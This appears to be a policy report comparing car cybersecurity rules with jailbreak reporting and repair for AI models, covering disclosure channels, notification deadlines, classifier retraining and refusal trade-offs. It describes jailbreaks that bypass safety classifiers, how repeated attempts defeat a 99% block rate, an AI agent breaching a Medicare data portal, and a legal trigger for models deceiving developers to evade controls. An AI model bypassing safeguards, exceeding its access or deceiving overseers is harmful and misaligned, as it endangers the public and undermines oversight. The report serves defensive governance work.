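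AI developers have an easier job with their own customers, since those who use a hosted model get new safeguards automatically. A warning is still useful to business customers who run their own safeguards, and essential for anyone running a copy of an open-weight model.

Three channels could help warn other developers, though only two of them handle jailbreaks.

#### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

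The Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats from particular attackers, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a policy brief from May 2026, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test their own models or to generate training examples that close a known gap. The Forum also set up legal safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which restricts what rival companies may tell each other.

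Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that, since the agreement, members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity.

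The update included no figures, so members may have exchanged thousands of jailbreaks or only a few batches. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Without revealing any prompts, it could report the number of jailbreaks shared and the typical time between one developer confirming a jailbreak and the others receiving it.

The Forum also covers much less of its industry than Auto-ISAC does. Its May list did not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was one of the cheaper models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. Until then, six companies could learn of a jailbreak promptly while the rest remain exposed.

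#### FLARE-AI's routing to CERT/CC

In FLARE-AI, the reporting form built by Longpre and colleagues, the finder answers a few questions and names the affected models. The software then suggests developers, security agencies, incident databases and coordinators that may need the report. The finder chooses which of them to notify, and FLARE-AI sends each a report in a standard format that the recipient's software can read.

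One possible recipient is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It has taken reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Auto-ISAC does not do this job, but someone needs to when a jailbreak affects several developers. CERT/CC can agree a single embargo with all the developers, so that the first to finish its fix doesn't publish while the others are still vulnerable.

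FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave date its release to July 2026 and note that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and the designers then clarified confusing terms and added missing answer options. These trials show that people can complete the form, but not how many reports have since reached CERT/CC or whether any led to a faster fix. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so the recipients are probably best placed to publish a count.

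Sending a dangerous jailbreak to many recipients also makes a leak more likely. A finder could limit the risk by first sending a description without the prompts, then giving the full method only to developers who confirm they need it.

#### The US government's clearinghouse

The US government's "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" deals with software vulnerabilities, which are a different kind of flaw from jailbreaks. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention jailbreaks. It told the Treasury to work with defence and cybersecurity agencies to set up the clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, check what the scans find and help distribute patches.

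The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination effort that does not order companies to fix flaws. At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that by August, experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. It is unclear how many vulnerabilities Gold Eagle has handled.

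Some jailbreaks can get a model to identify software vulnerabilities, as the reported bypass of Fable 5 did in June. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse could help fix that software, but Anthropic would still have to fix the bypass. Anthropic has promised to join the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify the government of "significant jailbreaks" and share the new safeguards it builds in response. The promise has no deadline, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

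The June case also suggests that a developer notifying the government should say which other models it has tested and what those models did. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass that prompted the export controls. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If officials had known this at the start, they might still have acted, but they would have had a better idea of how much danger Fable 5 added.

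### When companies must tell an authority

Duties to inform authorities differ in what triggers them and how quickly companies must act. The table gives the main rules for vehicles and AI models, along with the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| R155, paragraph 7.4 | The results of the carmaker's monitoring, including new attacks | The approval authority or its technical service | At least once a year, more often if relevant |
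| US vehicle safety law | The manufacturer determines that a defect is related to safety | NHTSA | Five working days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting | A national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available |
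| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting the product's security | The same bodies | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving the model | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
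| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

UNECE's rule has the longest deadline and one of the broadest triggers. Carmakers must report new attacks and confirm that the protections in their vehicles still work. The authority checks this information, can require a remedy, and can withdraw the carmaker's CSMS certificate if the report or response is inadequate. A yearly report is useful for spotting trends, but a carmaker that discovers a serious attack just after filing could argue that it has months before it must report again. The words "more frequently if relevant" are supposed to prevent this, though they leave a lot to the carmaker's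 judgment.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover most connected products sold in the EU but exclude vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval law, which applies R155. So if attackers exploited the same Bluetooth flaw in a smart speaker and a car, the speaker's manufacturer would have 24 hours to send an early warning, while the carmaker would have only its duty under R155. But PerfektBlue would probably not have triggered the Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities, since Volkswagen said there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

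The US deadline of five working days runs from when the manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, not necessarily from an engineer's first suspicion or a researcher's email. The company can therefore gain time by investigating slowly, although it risks a penalty if NHTSA concludes that it should have decided sooner.

Without a clear deadline, companies may take months to notify a government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An AI agent, rather than a jailbreak, caused this incident.

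### Whether a universal jailbreak is reportable before it harms anyone

Suppose a researcher sends a developer a universal jailbreak for its most capable public model. The developer confirms that the jailbreak makes the model give detailed help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The developer finds from its logs that nobody else has used the jailbreak, and nobody has been harmed.

**The EU code of practice** would probably not require an incident report. It defines a serious incident as an event that has already led to harm, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or major disruption to critical infrastructure. The definition also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of the model's trained parameters, but a researcher who obtains forbidden answers has not broken into the developer's systems.

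The AI Office might still learn of the jailbreak through another of the code's requirements. Developers that sign the code must give the office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if something materially undermines the explanation. A near miss can be a reason for an update. If the developer had argued that its safeguards would reliably block help with biological weapons, a universal jailbreak would undermine that argument. The developer would then have to revise the report within a reasonable time and send it to the office within five business days of finishing it. The office would probably find out about the jailbreak, but perhaps not until weeks after the developer did.

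**California's SB 53** would not require a report. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

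The last item requires no injury, so California already treats some near misses as reportable. But that item covers deception by the model, not jailbreaks by users. California could add confirmed universal jailbreaks to the list without changing the rest of the law.

A developer could also promise in its safety framework to report universal jailbreaks, which SB 53 would then require it to do. Anthropic promised in an announcement to notify the US government. Putting that promise in its framework, with a deadline, would make it much easier to enforce.

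**New York's RAISE Act** would lead to the same result, because its final definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's. The broader version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a critical failure of technical controls that provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would arguably have qualified, even if nobody had used it. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline but drops this trigger, which would have been the most useful one here.

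**The Cyber Resilience Act** would not apply to this example either. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's test doesn't qualify. The Act also may not cover hosted models, since it regulates products and covers online services mainly when a product depends on them.

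The developer could therefore confirm the jailbreak, fix it and tell none of these authorities, except possibly through a revised risk report in the EU. Voluntary publications would not fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a series of OpenAI reports on malicious use of its models, going back to February 2024. These reports are valuable, but they describe misuse that OpenAI has already found and disrupted, so a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would not belong in them.

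### Why US vehicle law asks for earlier notice

A carmaker in a similar position in the United States would have to report the flaw. If researchers showed that they could disable a car's brakes over the internet, and the manufacturer determined that this was a safety defect, it would have five working days to notify NHTSA, even if no crash had occurred. The notice also starts the process that leads to a recall.

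US vehicle law is also narrower in that it covers only safety risks. Simshauser gave the example of key fob weaknesses, which matter to owners and insurers but may pose no particular safety concern. PerfektBlue would probably be reportable only if attackers could get from the infotainment system to controls such as the steering.

The vehicle rule suits a universal jailbreak that gives access to weapons information fairly well, because the possible harm is severe and waiting for it to happen would defeat the purpose of reporting. The rule suits minor jailbreaks badly because people find jailbreaks all the time, whereas most car models never have a remotely exploitable brake flaw. An authority that received a report of every jailbreak would have trouble picking out those that mattered.

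The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument in its May brief, proposing to keep near misses and other early warning signs mostly in voluntary channels and reserve mandatory reports for incidents that meet precise criteria. It warns that vague definitions would produce too many reports, that short deadlines could force companies to report before they understand what happened, and that companies would share less with each other if doing so triggered a legal duty. These are real problems, although the Forum's members have an interest in keeping any such duty narrow because they would have to comply with it.

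The number of reports could be large. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research in which Gleave's team found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly known techniques. Requiring a separate report for each combination would be pointless, but a developer could report each underlying weakness once and add later variations to the same file.

The other two problems also have workable answers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires basic facts first and a full explanation later, so a company does not have to finish its analysis within a day. The deadline could run from the date a developer confirms a jailbreak on its own model, whether or not it has told anyone else, so that a company would take on no extra duty by warning a competitor.

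### A reporting duty for jailbreaks

A reasonable rule would require a developer to notify an authority within five working days of confirming a universal jailbreak that gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. If the developer saw in its logs that someone was already using the jailbreak for an attack, the limit would be 24 hours. Minor and narrow jailbreaks could go into a yearly summary like the one R155 requires, along with evidence that the developer's safeguards still work.

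The first notice could be short:

- the affected models and versions, and where people can use them;
- the kinds of harmful request that the jailbreak unlocks;
- the provisional severity rating, and when the developer made it;
- any signs that someone has used it;
- results from other companies' models, if the developer has tested them;
- temporary protections already in place, and when the developer expects a fuller fix.

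It would not need the prompts or the model's dangerous answers. Leaving them out would avoid creating a government database of working jailbreaks, which would be an attractive target for thieves. If the authority wanted to repeat the tests, it could ask to see this material later on a secure system.

The developer should be able to warn its competitors without waiting for the authority. If tests show that the jailbreak works on another company's model, the developer could tell that company the same day, through the Forum or directly. If the developer lacks access to the other models, CAISI or CERT/CC could arrange the tests and warn the companies affected, including those outside the Forum. Each company would confirm that the warning had reached the people responsible for its safeguards. In the PerfektBlue case, nobody obtained this confirmation from the fourth carmaker until the researchers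 contacted it themselves.

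## Making, testing and shipping the fix

R156 governs how a carmaker prepares and delivers a software update, whether it fixes a security vulnerability or adds a parking feature, but it doesn't require anyone to write one. The duty to deal with a vulnerability is in paragraph 7.2.2.3 of R155.

That paragraph of UNECE's text requires a carmaker to show that its processes will ensure that vulnerabilities needing a response are "mitigated within a reasonable timeframe". It gives no number of days, and the carmaker's own risk categories determine which vulnerabilities need a response. A mitigation only has to reduce risk, not eliminate the flaw. The same standard would be realistic for jailbreaks, which developers can seldom eliminate.

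### Taking an update through R156

Suppose a carmaker learns that forged messages can reach the power steering in one of its models, and its engineers write a fix. Under the original version of R156, from the UN (2021), an over-the-air update would go through roughly these steps:

1. The carmaker identifies the target vehicles. Cars of the same model may contain different steering units, so the model name alone is not enough.
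2. It checks that the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software of those cars, and works out which other systems depend on the steering software.
3. It assesses whether the update affects anything that an authority approved, or adds or changes a function. It must notify the authority of a change that affects the approval, and the authority can either accept the change or require a further test report.
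4. It tests the new software and records that the software passed.
5. It protects the update against tampering, so that the car installs only genuine software. R156 requires reasonable protection but leaves the method to the carmaker.
6. It tells the owner what the update is for, what will change, how long installation will take and which functions won't work in the meantime.
7. The car installs the update only if it has enough power to finish and to recover from a failure. If installing while driving could be dangerous, the carmaker must make sure that nobody can drive the car during installation. If someone has to recalibrate a sensor afterwards, a person with that skill must be present or in control.
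8. If the installation fails, the car returns to the previous version or enters a safe state, meaning a way of operating that carries no unreasonable risk.
9. The carmaker tells the owner whether the update worked and what it changed.

An authority approves a car with particular software, so inspectors need a way to check that the car still has it. R156 provides an identifier, the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of a UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation No. 79, so the steering software has an R79SWIN. Inspectors can read the number through the car's diagnostic port, and the carmaker must protect it against unauthorised changes.

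The RXSWIN changes only if the new software leads to a new or extended approval. A small security patch may require neither, leaving the number unchanged. An inspector who reads the expected RXSWIN therefore can't assume the car has every security fix.

The carmaker must also keep a record of each update's purpose, the target vehicles, the configuration of approved systems before and after the update, the systems it may affect, the conditions for installing it, and whether the carmaker sought approval. Authorities can ask for parts of this record during a recall or periodic inspection.

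The software update management system certificate, like the CSMS certificate, lasts at most three years. Its expiry has milder consequences, because existing type approvals remain valid.

The third step is probably the most awkward for an urgent fix. The 2021 text has no fast track for security updates, so a patch that changes approved steering behaviour goes through the same assessment as any other change. Some delay is reasonable, since a faulty steering update could hurt more people than the flaw it was meant to fix.

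### ISO 24089 and the 2026 amendments

The Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089, an engineering standard for vehicle software updates, as the closest match to R156. The UN's guidance on interpreting R156 refers to the standard's 2023 edition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a revised version of the guidance went to WP.29's June 2026 session and is still not mandatory. A carmaker that follows ISO 24089 should have much of its audit evidence ready, but the authority still judges the carmaker against R156.

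A depositary notice, the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026), made amendments to R156 binding from 4 June 2026 on every country that applies the regulation. The original text treated the RXSWIN as optional, but a working document in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the amended rule as requiring one for every approval that a carmaker assesses when it updates cars already on the road, unless the carmaker plans no updates for that system.

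Certificates must now name the series of amendments they apply to because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), a carmaker may have to change its management system to meet the new requirements.

### How long three carmakers took

General Motors took the longest. Researchers at two American universities found that they could take over a GM car through OnStar, its built-in communications system, and apply or disable the brakes. *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (Cluley, 2015) reports that the researchers warned the company in the spring of 2010. They also told federal regulators and kept the brand out of their published work.

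Softpedia reports that in 2011 GM and the mobile network Verizon tried to block OnStar from connecting to servers other than GM's, but failed. GM eventually repaired the cars with an over-the-air update, which Softpedia dates to early 2015. Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* puts the complete fix in late 2014.

The University of Washington's computer science department, whose members took part in the research, blames the industry's lack of preparation more than negligence (UW CSE, 2015). This is plausible, because few carmakers in 2010 had planned for a remote attack, but it explains a slow start better than a delay that lasted into a fourth year. Karl Koscher, one of the researchers, kept quiet at first because he thought carmakers weren't ready to produce a quick fix. GM's slowness later persuaded him that going public works better.

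The German motoring club ADAC hired an expert to find out what data BMW's cars were sending to the company, and the expert happened to discover that a thief could open the doors by mobile phone within minutes. ADAC's *BMW Connected Drive security loopholes* (2015) reports that 2.2 million BMW, Mini and Rolls-Royce cars were affected. The flaws also let an attacker track a car and read the owner's emails.

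BMW fixed the flaws by switching the cars to encrypted communication. This was quick partly because, according to BMW Group, it already used the same encryption for other services. Each car switched when it next connected to BMW's server, without new parts or a workshop visit. BMW expected to finish most of the work by 31 January 2015. ADAC gives no date for its first warning, but cars built from 9 December 2014 did not have the flaws, so BMW probably knew about them by then and needed at least seven weeks to fix the older cars.

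Tesla was the fastest to release a fix, rolling it out within ten days of receiving the report, according to The Next Web (2016). *Car Hacking Research* (2016), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese company Tencent, describes remotely controlling an unmodified Model S, both parked and moving. Tesla said the attack worked only when someone was using the car's web browser near a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot. The company sent the update over the air, so owners did not have to visit a dealer (Fortune, 2016).

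| Case | What an attacker could do | Warning | Fix | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM OnStar | Track the car, apply or disable the brakes | Spring 2010 | Late 2014 or early 2015 | Nearly five years |
| BMW ConnectedDrive | Open the doors, track the car, read emails | Probably by early December 2014 | Mostly by 31 January 2015 | Probably at least seven weeks |
| Tesla Model S | Control some systems, even while driving | September 2016 | September 2016 | Ten days |

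These times aren't strictly comparable, because Tesla's ten days end when the update started going out, while BMW's date is when most of the cars had changed over. The gap between GM and the other two is still far too large to be explained by that difference. Tesla and BMW could reach their cars wirelessly and had people ready to do it. GM had a wireless connection too, but needed years to turn it into a way of repairing cars.

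A carmaker that left a known brake flaw open for five years would have trouble calling that a reasonable timeframe under R155. A fix that took ten days and one that took seven weeks would probably both pass. The requirement rules out extreme delay, but gives a company that takes seven weeks little reason to aim for ten days.

Tesla's quick fix also did not prevent a later attack. In September 2016 the company added code signing, a check that new system software comes from Tesla. Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) describes how the team bypassed that check a year later and used newly discovered flaws to take control of several of the car's electronic control units again. Tesla sent out patches in July 2017, and most active cars received them.

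### How a developer fixes a jailbreak

The developer of a hosted model can deliver a fix with almost no difficulty, because the safeguards run on servers that it or its cloud partners control. Most of the work is deciding what to block. The developer cannot deliver fixes to open-weight copies.

Staff first reproduce the jailbreak on the model version named in the report. As a stopgap, they can block requests that closely resemble the reported prompt, restrict the affected feature or close accounts misusing it. Blocking near copies is fast, but an attacker may get around it by rewording the prompt.

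For a more lasting fix, the developer has people and AI models write many versions of the jailbreak, aimed at different forbidden requests. The developer also collects harmless requests that look similar, such as a programmer's question about why a login page rejects valid passwords. Without these, the classifier might learn to block everything on the subject.

The developer then retrains the classifier on both sets and its older training examples. It may also retrain the main model to refuse such requests, but this usually takes longer and could change how the model responds to other requests.

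Testing has to use variants of the jailbreak that were not in the training set, because a classifier can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. Testers should also repeat older jailbreaks, because retraining adjusts the whole classifier and can reopen a weakness that the developer had already fixed. Running a sample of ordinary requests through both versions shows how many more the new one refuses.

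Finally, the developer loads the new classifier onto its servers, perhaps for a small share of users first. At this step, the developer is better placed than any carmaker because its users don't have to install anything and it knows which version is running.

### The retrained Fable 5 classifier

Anthropic followed a process of this kind for the reported bypass of Fable 5. It knew of the bypass by 12 June 2026 and announced a new classifier on 30 June, 18 days later. Fable 5 was offline for nearly all of that time, so Anthropic could retrain and test without leaving a known vulnerability exposed. Most developers will have to fix jailbreaks while people are using the model.

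The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags.

An attacker who keeps trying can still get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and good monitoring should notice an account that triggers the classifier dozens of times. Even so, the safeguards behind the classifier matter more than one might assume from the 99% block rate.

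The figure also covers only the technique in the report. A determined attacker would change the technique, and Anthropic has published no block rate for altered versions. Anthropic does say that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That outside assessment is useful support, though Anthropic is the one reporting it and gives no numbers.

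In broader tests, defences have held for anywhere from six hours (GPT-5.5's in April) to 1,700 hours (Anthropic's in January). Different people ran these tests with different methods and budgets, so the results don't show which company's defences are stronger. But they suggest that a good result from one testing team is weak evidence about what the next will find.

### Why the fix is only partial

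A security flaw in a car is often a specific mistake in the code, such as accepting a command without checking who sent it. Once a programmer adds the check, testers can confirm that the car rejects commands from unauthorized senders. Other flaws may remain, as Tesla discovered, but this one is gone unless somebody reintroduces it.

A programmer can't fix a classifier by correcting a line of code, because it has learned from examples how to score each request for how dangerous it looks. The developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Retraining moves the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, but people can phrase a request in endless ways, so gaps remain. Anthropic therefore aims to find the major jailbreaks before criminals do.

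Better training cannot solve every case. A security engineer and a criminal may ask exactly the same question about a weakness in a server, and a classifier that receives only the text cannot tell them apart. Access controls can help. Vetted partners can use Mythos 5, so Anthropic can block more of the ambiguous requests from the general public without cutting those partners off.

Some failures of AI safeguards are ordinary software errors. A developer might forget to connect the classifier to one of its products. Engineers can correct such a mistake completely and should treat it like any other bug.

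### What a stricter threshold costs

An invented example shows what happens when a developer blocks more requests. Suppose a model receives a million programming requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks those at or above a threshold. The last column gives how many extra harmless requests the classifier refuses for each extra harmful one it blocks, compared with the setting named.

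| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Extra refusals per extra harmful request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 80 | 900 | 100 | 2,000 | – |
| Threshold 60 | 970 | 30 | 12,000 | 143, compared with 80 |
| Threshold 40 | 990 | 10 | 60,000 | 2,400, compared with 60 |
| Threshold 80 after retraining | 960 | 40 | 5,000 | 50, compared with 80 before retraining |

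Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 stops 70 more harmful requests and refuses 10,000 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 40 stops only 20 more harmful requests and refuses another 48,000 harmless ones. Each step refuses more harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, because the remaining harmful requests look increasingly like normal work.

Lowering the threshold also makes monitoring harder. At a threshold of 80, nearly a third of the blocked requests are harmful, so a person who reviews them will soon find misuse. At 40, only about one in 62 is harmful.

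Retraining does better in this example because it moves the boundary mainly around the new jailbreak. It blocks slightly fewer harmful requests than a threshold of 60 but refuses 7,000 fewer harmless ones. A developer in a hurry could lower the threshold on the first day and raise it again once the retrained classifier is ready.

The acceptable number of mistaken refusals depends on what the harmful requests could lead to. Refusing 2,400 harmless requests might be worthwhile to block one request for help with a biological weapon, but hardly to block one for help with a nuisance attack on a website. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, makes mistaken refusals less disruptive, since most programmers still get a usable answer.

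### A deadline and proof of repair

The phrase "within a reasonable timeframe" works tolerably for cars because an authority examines the carmaker's processes and can withdraw its certificate. No such authority oversees AI developers, so a deadline in days would be more useful for them.

The deadline should have two stages, because adding temporary protection is much faster than retraining a classifier. For a universal jailbreak that gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, a developer could reasonably have three days from confirmation to add temporary protection and 30 days to deploy a tested fix. For less serious jailbreaks, the deadline could be 60 days, to match the period after which Transluce publishes. Anthropic took 18 days for Fable 5, so 30 seems achievable, although Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry.

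Developers could gain time by confirming reports slowly, so they should also have to confirm or reject a serious report within about five working days. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should make that deadline easy to meet. A developer that needs longer than 30 days could explain the delay to the finder and to whichever authority received its notice.

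A short deadline has a drawback. The quickest way to meet it is to lower the threshold and refuse far more harmless requests. Proof of repair should therefore include the cost of the fix as well as its effect:

- how often the safeguards block the reported jailbreak;
- how often they block new variants, written by people who did not work on the fix;
- whether older jailbreaks still fail;
- how many harmless requests the safeguards refuse, before and after the change.

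The number of attempts matters too. If a tester makes 30 attempts and the safeguards block all of them, the jailbreak could still plausibly work almost 10% of the time. The tester would need about 300 blocked attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the jailbreak works less than 1% of the time, and that result would apply only to attempts like the ones tested. A developer that announces a block rate should say how many attempts it made and who wrote them.

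Developers should also stop marking jailbreak reports "resolved" when they have only made the jailbreak harder to use. R155's word, "mitigated", is more accurate. By using it, developers would also let the finder know that they welcome a second report about a variant.

### Records of safeguard changes

AI developers could apply much of R156's record-keeping to their safeguards. The draft duty for jailbreaks already includes a log of every change, and R156 is a good guide to what each entry should contain.

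| R156 | Equivalent for a safeguard change |
|---|---|
| Identifier for approved software, before and after | Version number for the whole set of safeguards, before and after |
| List of target vehicles | Models, products and cloud platforms that use the new safeguards |
| Compatibility with each car's last known configuration | Test results for each model that the classifier protects |
| Purpose, and systems affected | The jailbreak report behind the change, and the kinds of request affected |
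| Confirmation that the update passed its tests | Block rates and refusals of harmless requests, with the number of attempts |
| Return to the previous version, or a safe state | The safeguards that take over if the new ones fail |

The version number would probably help most. One researcher complained that a jailbreak still worked after Anthropic had marked it resolved. With version numbers, he and the company could have found out whether the fix never worked or a later change undid it. The developer could show the number in the account settings or return it with each answer, so finders can quote it in their reports.

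Recovering from a failed update needs more thought for an AI model than for a car. Restoring the previous software brings the old flaw back in both cases, but the car's owner at least gets a working car. If a new classifier fails and the developer restores the old one, a jailbreak that has already spread online will work again immediately. It is safer to send the affected requests to a less capable model until the new classifier works.

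R156's rule on telling users about an update in advance should apply only in part to AI models. Drivers need to know beforehand because the car may be unusable during installation. A model's users lose nothing by hearing about a fix afterwards, and announcing it early could prompt attackers to use the jailbreak while it still works. The developer should promptly tell businesses that build on the model if their customers are likely to see more refusals.

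A developer may change its classifiers many times a year, so keeping full records of every small adjustment would be a burden. Software can fill in most of each log entry automatically, and full test results could be required only for changes that are made in response to a jailbreak report or that loosen a safeguard. The log should stay confidential because it would show attackers which weaknesses the developer had recently been working on.

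The developer should also keep a working copy of each retired classifier and the model version it protected. If a finder and the developer later disagreed about a fix, an auditor could run the jailbreak against the safeguards in use on the day of the report.

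## Dealing with cars and models that a fix cannot reach

A fix protects only the cars and models that receive it. In 2023, Hyundai and Kia released free software for millions of American cars that thieves had learned to steal. Almost two years later, dealers had installed it in only about 40% of the eligible cars. Developers of open-weight models have a harder problem, because they don't know who holds the copies.

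### How the Hyundai and Kia thefts spread

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless it recognises the electronic code in the owner's key. No US rule requires one, but most carmakers fitted them anyway. Immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's 2015 model lines, compared with 96% of other manufacturers', according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body. The same Hyundai and Kia models had immobilisers in Canada and Europe, according to Used Car News' *AG Coalition Settles with Kia, Hyundai*.

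This made little difference before 2020, when insurers received theft claims for Hyundais and Kias about as often as for other cars. Claims began to rise in mid-2020, and then young thieves known as the Kia Boys posted videos showing how to start the cars without a key. The method took seconds and needed only household items (Leong, 2026, *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup*). By the second half of 2023, theft claims for the two brands were more than 11 times as frequent as in early 2020, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*.

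Thefts of Hyundais and Kias in Minneapolis and Saint Paul rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025). The office linked the 2022 thefts in Minneapolis alone to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 crashes.

Nobody kept an official national count of the deaths. In February 2023, NHTSA's *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft* reported at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised* found that news outlets had covered 42 crashes by then. The consultancy's later count, also from news stories, reached 132 crashes and 44 deaths since June 2021.

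### The software update and the cars it missed

The update covered cars from model years 2011 to 2022. It lengthened the alarm from 30 seconds to a minute and prevented the engine from starting unless a key was in the ignition. Owners had to take the car to a dealer for the update, then lock it with the key fob each time to activate the protection. They also got a window sticker to warn off thieves.

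By December 2024 dealers had updated about 2.6 million (40%) of the 6.5 million cars the two companies listed as eligible. Automotive Dive reported about 60% for the previous July. The two sources may have counted different groups of cars, since the companies' list could include cars that had already been scrapped. Among listed Hyundais that still had insurance in December 2024, 42% to 73% had the update, depending on the state, so more than a quarter lacked it even in the best state.

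The update did help. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for updated and other eligible cars in 2023 and 2024, adjusting for the model, the location and the driver's age, among other things:

| Type of claim | Updated cars compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| All theft, including parts and contents | 46% lower |
| Theft of the whole car | 52% lower |
| Vandalism | 50% higher |

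The institute thinks vandalism rose because thieves damaged updated cars before finding that they wouldn't start. The adjustments cannot remove every difference between the owners. Owners who visit a dealer for the update may also park more carefully, so the update's real effect may be somewhat smaller.

Cutting theft claims by 46% for 40% of the cars would reduce them by only about 18% overall, assuming thieves would otherwise have targeted those cars and the rest equally. But claims for the eligible cars fell by about 70% between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, and claims for cars without the update fell too. The institute suggests that publicity about the update deterred thieves from trying to steal cars with or without it. The fashion for stealing these cars may also have passed.

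About a fifth of the affected cars could not receive the software. At first the companies offered little for these cars except steering wheel locks. By February 2023 they had supplied just over 26,000 locks through the police, for a problem involving 8.3 million cars. In December 2023 they introduced a metal sleeve that protects the ignition cylinder. NHTSA described the sleeve as a hardware modification for cars not eligible for the software.

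Some thieves also got past the update, according to the states that investigated. Fortune (2025) reports that thieves had stolen one man's car nine times, including seven times after he got the software update. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it helps explain why the states wanted a physical fix for every car.

### Who paid for the repairs

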